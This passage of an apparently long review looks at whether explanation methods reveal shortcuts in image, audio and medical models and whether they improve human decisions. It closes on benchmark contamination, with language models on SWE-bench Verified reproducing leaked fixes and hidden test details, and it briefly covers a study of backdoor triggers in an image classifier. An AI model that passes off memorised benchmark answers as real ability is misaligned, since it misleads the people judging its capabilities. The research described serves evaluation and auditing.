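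SpRAy also led the team to a fault in the neural network that they had missed when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so a program added padding to the borders of the others. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is better evidence for discovery than most experiments with planted faults, because the fault was real and nobody was looking for it. But a single success does not show how often SpRAy misses such faults.

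### Would the heatmap have marked the tag anyway?

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues question why the tag stood out. A tag has sharp edges and bright letters, so an attribution method might highlight it whether or not the model relies on it. To test this, they made three data sets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the animal. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each data set and tested every network on all three kinds of data.

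| Training data | AUC, watermark as a clue | AUC, watermark on half of each | AUC, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark as a clue | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the networks in the top row had learned to use the watermark. If attribution methods show what a model has learned, they should give the watermark much more importance in those networks than in the others.

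To measure this, the team divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for pictures with one, whichever data the network had been trained on. For the networks trained on pictures with watermarks, the table shows how much of the variation in this ratio depended on whether the test picture had a watermark, and how much on whether the watermark had been a clue in training.

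| Method | Explained by a watermark in the test picture | Explained by the watermark being a clue in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon version | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta version | 67% | 3% |
| Edge detector, no model | 39% | 0% |

The watermark received slightly more importance when it had been a clue, but the difference was too small for a developer to see. It received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. An edge detector, which doesn't use a model at all, produced heatmaps that looked much like the others.

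Clark and colleagues also reversed the pixel scale so that higher values meant darker pixels. The pictures looked the same, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP now assigned less importance to the watermark's area when the watermark was present than when it was absent. For these methods, much of the original effect apparently came from how the pictures were stored.

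These results don't undermine the finding that the horse model relied on tags. Lapuschkin's team showed this by cutting and pasting the tags, and that evidence doesn't depend on a heatmap. The results do cast doubt on whether LRP marked the tag because the model relied on it. Some evidence that it did comes from the neural network's heatmap for the same picture, which highlighted the horse and rider although the tag was just as visible. However, the two models were of different kinds, so this was not a controlled comparison.

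The experiment has limits too. The team ignored whether importance counted for or against "dog", although including this might have distinguished the networks better. A network trained on the balanced pictures may also need the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. An explanation that marked those pixels would be faithful, but a developer could mistake them for a shortcut and make the model worse by removing them. Networks trained without watermarks cannot have learned this subtraction, though an unfamiliar watermark did lower their scores slightly, as the bottom row of the AUC table shows.

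There is also evidence that some methods respond to what a model learns. He and colleagues gradually trained an image classifier to give a chosen label whenever a small trigger appeared in the picture. They saved copies of the model during training, explained each copy's prediction for the same picture with the trigger, and measured what share of the trigger was among the 10% of features ranked most important. In their example, this share rose with the model's probability for the chosen label when they used Saliency (correlation 0.979). The correlation was 0.607 with LIME. The picture never changed, so its bright or sharp parts cannot explain the rise. But such a trigger is meant to decide the label on its own, whereas Clark's watermark was only one clue among many, and weaker reliance may be harder to see.

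### Repairing a model once someone knows the fault

Delzer and Bender compared ways of correcting faulty models in April 2026. One of their tasks was to recognise smiling faces in pictures with a watermark in the corner. In the harder version, 98% of the smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the others had a faint one. The training and validation data together had only 1,000 pictures, so just ten smiling faces had a faint watermark and just ten unsmiling faces had a bold one. The uncorrected model was right on 94% of the validation pictures.

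The researchers scored models by their average accuracy over the four groups, which are smiling and unsmiling faces with bold and faint watermarks:

$$\text{AGA} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g=1}^{4} \text{accuracy}_g$$

A model that uses only the watermark gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, so it scores 50%. The uncorrected model scored 51.3% on new pictures.

Two of the five correction methods, deep feature reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO, do not use explanations. DFR retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly. The other three methods use explanations. Two of them find the direction in the network's internal values that represents the fault, much as TCAV does. One then removes that direction, and the other penalises the model for responding to it.

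Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes a small, realistic change to each picture that reverses the model's answer. If the change only darkens the watermark and the model switches to "smiling", an expert looking at the new picture will say that the person still isn't smiling. CFKD then adds the picture to the training data with the correct label. The table gives the average group accuracy for one version of each of the five tasks.

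| Task and spurious signal | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, with the background's brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, with a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, with gender | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancer in tissue, with the hospital's colours | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles, with their size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

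Across nine versions of these tasks, CFKD did best on six, another method based on explanations on two, and DFR on one. So explanations can be useful for repair, but the comparison was not quite even. A model trained on balanced data stood in for CFKD's expert, which gave CFKD information that the faulty model's own data lacked. DFR had to reuse pictures from the original training data, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. Bender also led the research that introduced CFKD.

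The expert in CFKD only has to recognise a smile and does not need to suspect the watermark. This avoids the problem Kaur's participants had when they looked at a fault without recognising it. But it may take a lot of work, because the program made four altered versions of each picture, so a human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 for a data set of 1,000.

### Finding the affected groups automatically

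The other four correction methods require labels showing which pictures have the spurious signal. In the main comparison, Delzer and Bender supplied the correct group labels. A developer would not normally have these, so the researchers repeated the experiment with groups they found using SpRAy. For four of the nine versions, they could not get a complete set of usable labels. SpRAy worked almost perfectly on the squares, where the signal was the brightness of the whole background, but not on the hair pictures, where the signal was gender.

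SpRAy had been good at problems where the signal was a watermark, as it was in the harder version of the smiling task. But this test was harder than the horse pictures, because every face had a watermark and only its strength varied. SpRAy put 30 pictures in one group that should have had ten, and only 20% of the 30 belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, the method that penalises the model for responding to the watermark reached 57.0%, compared with 68.7% with the correct labels.

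Automatic grouping almost never gave usable results. The researchers had to try many settings, plot the heatmaps as points and draw the groups by hand. They knew which signal they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have found the same groups.

SpRAy sometimes found patterns that nobody had planted. In the tissue pictures, it grouped a few that had a black bar across part of the image, all from the same class. In the hair pictures, it often grouped people by the colour of the background. The researchers counted these results as failures because they were looking for the planted signal, but a developer looking for unknown faults would want to know about both patterns. The researchers did not test whether the models relied on either one.

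### Describing a fault in words

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes report better results for automatic discovery in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (September 2026). They trained models to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids in sound recordings. For each sound, they made one data set in which it always occurred with a particular companion, such as laughter with applause, and one without the companion. They counted a model as having learned the shortcut if it did significantly worse on recordings without the companion, and four models did. For running liquid with women's speech, for example, average recall (the share of each category that the model recognises) fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The model trained on dogs with ticking clocks did no worse without the clocks, so it served as a control.

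To explain a prediction, the researchers divided the recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silenced different pieces and measured how the model's output changed. They kept the 10% of pieces that mattered most to the prediction. Six audio-captioning models then described these pieces. For each captioning model, a language model used the captions from 30 recordings of a class to list up to five recurring sounds that set the class apart from the others. A sound entered the final list if at least three of the six captioning models agreed on it.

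| Sound to recognise | Companion | Shortcut learned? | Companion in the final list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | Yes | "Laughter" |
| Car | Men's speech | Yes | "Male speech" |
| Liquid | Women's speech | Yes | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | Yes | Only as "continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | No | No |

The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts without anyone specifying them in advance. A word such as "laughter" in a list of reasons for recognising applause is also easier to question than a bright patch on a heatmap. Bolaños and colleagues add that someone could identify the sound vaguely described as "continuous sound" by playing the fragments.

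The researchers report no false alarms, but they counted only whether the method named the planted companion. The list for the applause model trained without laughter included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". They traced the beeps to music that had been cut off abruptly and the explosion to misheard applause. A developer who did not know where the fault was would have to investigate all of these. The researchers also judged the lists themselves, knowing the answer, and did not test whether other people would pick out the shortcut.

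The dog and clock recordings come closest here to Clark's test, because they contained ticking that the model did not rely on, and the method correctly left the ticking out. But this is only one case, and the describing models might have missed a quiet clock even if it had mattered. A stronger test would run the model trained without laughter on recordings that contain it and check whether "laughter" still appears in the list.

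## Whether explanations improve decisions

A doctor using a model has little time and only one prediction to consider, perhaps with one explanation, whereas a developer looking for shortcuts the model has learned can study hundreds of explanations and test a suspicion by editing the inputs. Supporters of explanations, including Ribeiro and colleagues, say that explanations help the doctor too, because a doctor who sees the reasons for a prediction can tell when to follow it.

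A doctor using a model can follow advice that is wrong (overreliance) or reject advice that is right (underreliance). An explanation that only increased trust, by making every prediction more convincing, would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. To help the doctor tell good advice from bad, explanations need to make wrong predictions less convincing than right ones.

### What better decisions could be worth

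Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. Their main example is a doctor who has to decide whether a patient should have a biopsy. Each combination of action $a$ and true state $s$ gets a score:

$$u(a, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{biopsy, and the patient has the disease} \\ 0 & \text{biopsy, and the patient does not} \\ 0.5 & \text{no biopsy} \end{cases}$$

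If a patient has the disease with probability $p$, a biopsy scores $p$ on average, so it is the better choice only when $p$ is above 0.5.

Suppose 20% of patients have a 0.9 chance of disease and the other 80% have a 0.15 chance, so 30% have the disease overall. A doctor who knows only this average should do no biopsies, which scores 0.50. A doctor who can tell the two groups apart should biopsy only the first group, which scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. Most doctors would probably score between these two values.

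| Who gets a biopsy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.30 |
| No one | 0.50 |
| The high-risk group and a quarter of the others | 0.51 |
| The high-risk group and a tenth of the others | 0.55 |
| The high-risk group only | 0.58 |

Guo and colleagues define the most that anyone could gain from using the information about each patient, $x$, as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid x\big]\Big] - \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

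Here the difference is 0.58 − 0.50, or 0.08. It depends on the decision and the data, not on any explanation, so researchers can calculate it before they recruit doctors. If it is close to zero, there is little point in testing explanations for that decision.

Next, the researchers need to know how well doctors do without explanations. If doctors already send the whole high-risk group and a quarter of the low-risk group for biopsies, they score 0.51, and an explanation can add at most 0.07. Finally, an experiment measures how much the explanation adds. If it cut unnecessary biopsies from a quarter of the low-risk group to a tenth, the score would rise by about 0.04, a little over half of the possible gain.

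Guo and colleagues tested this on real hospital records with chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a heart condition. The largest possible gain was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without information about individual patients. They also calculated how well an ideal reasoner would do with only the explanation. Similar past cases were more useful than LIME or SHAP scores, but no explanation was nearly as useful as the X-ray.

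### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

An explanation method such as LIME takes a patient's data $x$ and the model's prediction $\hat{y}$ and computes an explanation $z$ from them. Guo and colleagues prove that $z$ adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has $x$ and $\hat{y}$. Once these two are known, $z$ is fixed, so seeing it cannot change the probability of disease:

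$$p(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = p(s \mid x, \hat{y})$$

If the reasoner's probability stays the same, the reasoner makes the same choice and gets the same score. This also holds for LIME, because its random samples carry no information about the patient's health. If the reasoner has all of the model's inputs, the prediction is redundant too. In the biopsy example, an ideal doctor who sees the X-ray of a high-risk patient already knows that the chance of disease is 0.9, and neither a risk score nor a heatmap can improve that estimate.

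Any benefit must therefore come from helping people use the information they already have. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner who could benefit. The first misses information in the X-ray, such as a faint shadow, which a heatmap might make easier to notice. The second judges the probabilities correctly but chooses inconsistently, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation could help this person estimate whether the prediction is right by showing whether the model relied on sensible features.

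Both of these people know something about the disease. A person who does not know how the features relate to the disease, or how often the model is right, has no basis for judging the prediction or the explanation. To help them, an explanation would have to state something they can use directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

Explanations can still help developers find leakage, despite the proof. The proof concerns an ideal reasoner who knows how inputs relate to outcomes among the patients who need a decision, and who therefore does not need to know what the model relies on. A developer who suspects leakage lacks that knowledge, and so can learn something new from an explanation, for example that the model depends on a patient number.

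The proof also does not cover a loan officer who sees only a risk score and not the application. An explanation that lists missed payments gives this officer new information about the applicant, though reading the application would also do that.

### Visible weights and overpriced apartments

If explanations help people use what they know, they should help when a model makes a mistake that an ordinary person could spot. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood using a linear regression. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but the researchers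 chose the apartments and weights so that the predictions were almost always the same and any difference in people's estimates came from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed their model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

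The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for this unusual combination and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In every group that saw the model's prediction, people gave higher estimates than people who had no model. Those who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who could not, even though the weights showed that the extra money came from the bathrooms. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people, in which the researchers cut all prices to a tenth to match typical American home prices.

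The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this in a fourth experiment by warning half of the participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less. Estimates improved with the warning, and people who saw the weights no longer differed significantly from those who didn't.

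The participants were not property experts, and a table of weights is different from an explanation of a single prediction. Still, the model was very easy to read, and people needed no special knowledge to notice its mistake. When planning the experiment, the researchers saw from the weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, so they knew which apartments it would overprice. The same display that helped them find this fault hindered participants who were trying to price an apartment.

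### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Many earlier experiments had found that people made better decisions when they were shown explanations of a model's predictions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the model in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people using it.

| Task in an earlier experiment | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
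|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In each case, people would have done better by accepting every prediction. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy just by making people accept more predictions. To find out whether explanations help people recognise the model's mistakes, researchers need a task at which people and the model are about equally good. On such a task, accepting every prediction gains little, and people and the model together can do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

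Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for three such tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether 50 reviews were positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions, close to people's accuracy without help. Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for an overall score above 90%, which they could not reach by always agreeing with the model.

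Each condition of each task had about 100 participants. One group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of highlighted words that LIME picked as reasons for the answer. For the test questions, it was a short argument that the researchers wrote based on a preparation book.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the model scored 84% alone, and people who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%. Adding LIME's reasons for the answer gave 88%. On the other two tasks, people with the model also did better than either people or the model alone, but no type of explanation significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence.

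The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the test questions, people who saw reasons for the model's answer did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. If a model is right on 42 of 50 reviews, and an explanation leads someone to accept one more right answer and one more wrong answer, their total score stays the same. But they make one more error on the only eight reviews where their own judgement was needed.

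On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious errors and learned to rely on the model less. If so, explanations may be less persuasive to people who are confident of their own answer.

The researchers also tried to reduce overreliance by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in uncertain cases, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because a person who doubts the model still has to find the right answer. When a human expert chose the highlighted phrases for these explanations, 70% of participants found the model's help with the beer reviews useful, compared with 57% of those who saw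 only its confidence. Yet this group was not significantly more accurate, so people's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps.

Guo and colleagues later analysed these data with their framework. On the reviews, the effect of explanations on accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. They found that the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already captured. People who can read a review already understand words such as "disappointing" without an explanation. Researchers could therefore have predicted the result with a calculation beforehand.

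In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone did little better than guessing. Heatmaps of the words the model relied on raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, and showing similar example reviews raised it by eight. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by seven. Most of the heatmaps' benefit may therefore have come from people trusting an accurate model more, or reading more carefully, rather than from knowing which words the model relied on.

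### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The studies using reviews and apartments don't show whether experts would do better in their own field. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

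Each clinician assessed two patients without a model and then six with one. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. For this biased model, the heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, in areas outside the lungs where a clinician would not look for pneumonia.

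Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that level.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models. They should have been most useful with these models, since they showed that the predictions rested on the wrong part of the image. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study cannot rule out a worthwhile benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without a model.

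This study tests the claim more directly than the earlier experiments, because the participants were trained to make these diagnoses and the fault was visible. However, each clinician saw only three biased predictions. DeGrave's team needed many images to find out what their COVID-19 model relied on, even though they knew what they were looking for. Sarah Jabbour, who led the clinical study, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. For example, a clinician has to know how such maps work to recognize that a bright patch over the spine can mean the model ignores the lungs.

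People can misread heatmaps on ordinary photographs too. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), online workers tried to identify which wrong label a model had given a picture. In one experiment, they succeeded 73% of the time without a visual explanation and 63% of the time with one. The workers had to understand the model's mistake rather than make a decision, but a doctor judging whether a prediction is wrong needs some of the same understanding.

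Some medical experiments report better results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations made people more accurate, but participants received only correct advice from a mock-up system. When all the advice is correct, anything that persuades people to follow it will make them more accurate. The experiment shows that explanations can reduce underreliance, but its researchers acknowledge that wrong advice might have had a different effect.

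A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, assessed 51 studies and rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's predictions and finally with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions. Adding the heatmaps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The heatmaps always came last, so part of that gain could reflect practice or another look at the scans.

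In another of the eight, an opinion survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps as easy to understand and trustworthy. A third study compared three kinds of explanation in an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. Counterfactual explanations did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Neither study shows that these explanations would improve doctors' decisions.

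### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report how well people and the AI system each did alone and how well they did together. The experiments produced 370 effect sizes, which Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe as 370 studies. One experiment can produce several effect sizes if it tests several kinds of help or measures performance in more than one way.

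To compare results measured in different units, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' $g$,

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}} - \bar{x}_{\text{alone}}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is average performance, $s$ is the standard deviation and $J$ is a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average $g$ of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average of −0.23. Combinations beat both partners on average when people were more accurate than the AI, and did worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

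Experiments that included explanations did not differ significantly from those that didn't on either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. The finding is good evidence against a large, dependable benefit, but weaker evidence about any particular explanation, because the experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and models. The average effect can also be near zero if explanations help in some settings and harm in others.

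In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in the same 74 papers. Most experiments did not tell participants whether their decisions were correct, so people had little chance to learn when the model was reliable. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback. For experiments with explanations, Berger's team reported in September 2026 how well people and AI did together compared with the better of the two alone.

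| Experiments with explanations | Effect sizes | Average $g$ | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback on outcomes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations may help mainly when people can learn from experience which predictions to trust. But the positive estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so something else about the experiments with feedback may explain the difference.

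Testing whether people and AI together do better than either alone also doesn't show whether the explanation caused the improvement. Bansal's participants had feedback and explanations and did better than the model, which counts as success by this measure. But people who had feedback and only the model's confidence did equally well.

Even if feedback is what makes explanations useful, many doctors receive little of it. A doctor who decides against a biopsy may not learn for years, if ever, whether the patient had the disease. The feedback is also one-sided, because the biopsies the doctor does order reveal only some of the model's mistakes.

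### Explanations that let people check the answer

A few experiments have found clear benefits. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) accounts for these results by arguing that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Someone who asks where Albert Einstein was born can check the answer "Ulm" at once if the system highlights the sentence that states it in a trusted encyclopedia. Someone who wants to know whether a maze has a way out can follow a path that the system has drawn. In both cases, finding the answer takes much longer than checking it.

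Feature attribution rarely lets a person verify a model's answer. Fok and Weld describe a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A model that wrongly labels the review positive can highlight the praise, which really is positive. To discover the mistake, a person has to read the whole review, which is the task that the model was supposed to help with. A model may also give the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices the reason may reject the answer.

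Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from published experiments and judged that the explanation let people verify the model's answer in five. In all five, people and the model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three, two of them from Bansal's team, it did, but people did as well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, and the five successes involved mazes and answering questions, not diagnoses or loans.

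Checking is valuable because it lets a person benefit even from a poor model. If the model is right with probability $m$, the person alone with probability $h$, and the person recognises every correct answer from the model, their accuracy together is

$$m + (1 - m)\,h$$

Fok and Weld give the example of a model that is right 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. If the person can check the model's answers, they can accept the correct ones and work out the rest themselves, which brings their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Without a way to check the answers, the person would do best to ignore the model.

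This argument makes an explanation's faithfulness to the model less important for a single decision. If a drawn path leads out of the maze, it does not matter whether the program found it that way. A perfectly faithful list of weights may be no help in checking a diagnosis. Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions about individual cases and accept that explanations may be useful for debugging or auditing a model, where a person needs to know how the model works rather than whether one answer is right.

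Many predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, can't be verified when the decision has to be made because they depend on events that have not happened yet. For the same reason, Fok and Weld object to judging people's reliance on a model by how each case turns out. Two borrowers may submit identical loan applications, and one may repay while the other defaults. A lender who followed the model's advice on both made the same decision twice, but one of those decisions would count as overreliance under the usual definition. In the biopsy example, the doctor was right to order biopsies for all the high-risk patients, even though one in ten turns out to be healthy. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people follow the model when it is more likely than they are to be correct.

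Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can improve decisions without making the model's answer verifiable. For example, a sign that the model is unreliable for a certain kind of patient proves nothing about the patient's disease, but it could lead a doctor to rely more on an examination whose results the model doesn't use. This seems right in theory, but the experiment on fake hotel reviews supports it only weakly, since random highlighting helped almost as much as real explanations. The argument is also partly compatible with Fok and Weld's position, because Fok and Weld ask whether people with explanations can do better than both the model alone and people alone, while Guo and colleagues count any improvement.

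### Making it easier to check

Even when people can check an answer, they may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simple version of this idea, a person checks when

$$q \cdot b > c$$

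where $q$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $b$ is the benefit of catching the mistake and $c$ is the cost of checking. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, it does not lower $c$, and people will go on accepting the model's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that this explains many of the disappointing results from earlier experiments.

They tested the idea on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to choose which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path. When the advice was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

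The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and people chose the right exit more often. Following a line through a large maze is much easier than solving it. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the line with written directions for the same path, such as "left, up, right".

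Making the mistake more obvious helped further. In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Higher rewards also reduced overreliance in another study, where 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. If the advice is wrong a fifth of the time, then by the simple formula, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower.

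These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, which earlier results had put in doubt. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, and everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall. The highlighted path also showed a proposed solution to the maze, not how a trained model had reached its prediction. LIME and SHAP scores for a wrong diagnosis may have no visible flaw.

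Researchers can also make people think harder without changing the explanation, such as by making them wait before they see it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment where these measures reduced overreliance but also made people follow correct advice less often. Participants did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, which would make these measures hard to introduce in a busy hospital.

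Some medical software may allow the kind of checking that worked in the mazes. If a program marks a possible fracture that a doctor overlooked, the doctor can look at that spot again and may recognise the break at once. But if a program estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of dying and lists age, fever and asthma as its reasons, the doctor can't tell from the list whether the patient will survive.

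## The same demand applied to large language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge collection of documents, many from the web. Developers then train it to answer questions and, increasingly, to work as an agent that carries out tasks with many steps, such as repairing a program. They compare models by their scores on shared sets of test tasks, called benchmarks. These scores can hide leakage and unwanted behaviour, just as the scores of models that read X-rays can. But practitioners can also examine a new kind of explanation, because a language model can write out its reasoning.

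### Test questions in the training data

The usual form of leakage in language models is benchmark contamination, where the training data include the test questions, often with their answers. Developers can easily collect this material by accident with the rest of the training data, because most benchmarks are public and people post solutions and discuss them online.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) describes the main ways to detect contamination. Someone with access to the training data can search it for runs of words from the benchmark, though this misses paraphrases. A benchmark's creators can plant a unique string in their files, since a model that reproduces the string must have been trained on text containing it. Outsiders can check whether a model gives suspiciously high probabilities to the exact wording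 of test questions, or whether it does better on the original questions than on paraphrases.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard benchmark for coding agents. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a bug report from a public software project and the code as it was before the repair, and hidden tests check the model's solution. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name missing from the bug report. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included this parameter and roughly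 which version of the software had introduced it. The reasoning exposed the leak, much as a list of features can show that a model uses a patient number.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on every task for up to 15 turns. A judge model assessed how much information in their answers GPT-5 had not supplied. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's ID.

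Recalling a detail is weaker evidence of memorisation than reproducing a whole repair. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for files in the benchmark and up to 53% of the time for files outside it. Models may get some of these paths right because programmers usually organise their files in similar ways.

OpenAI did not measure how much contamination raised the scores. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that the faulty tasks make up about 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well, and leaked solutions may also have helped it with ordinary tasks.

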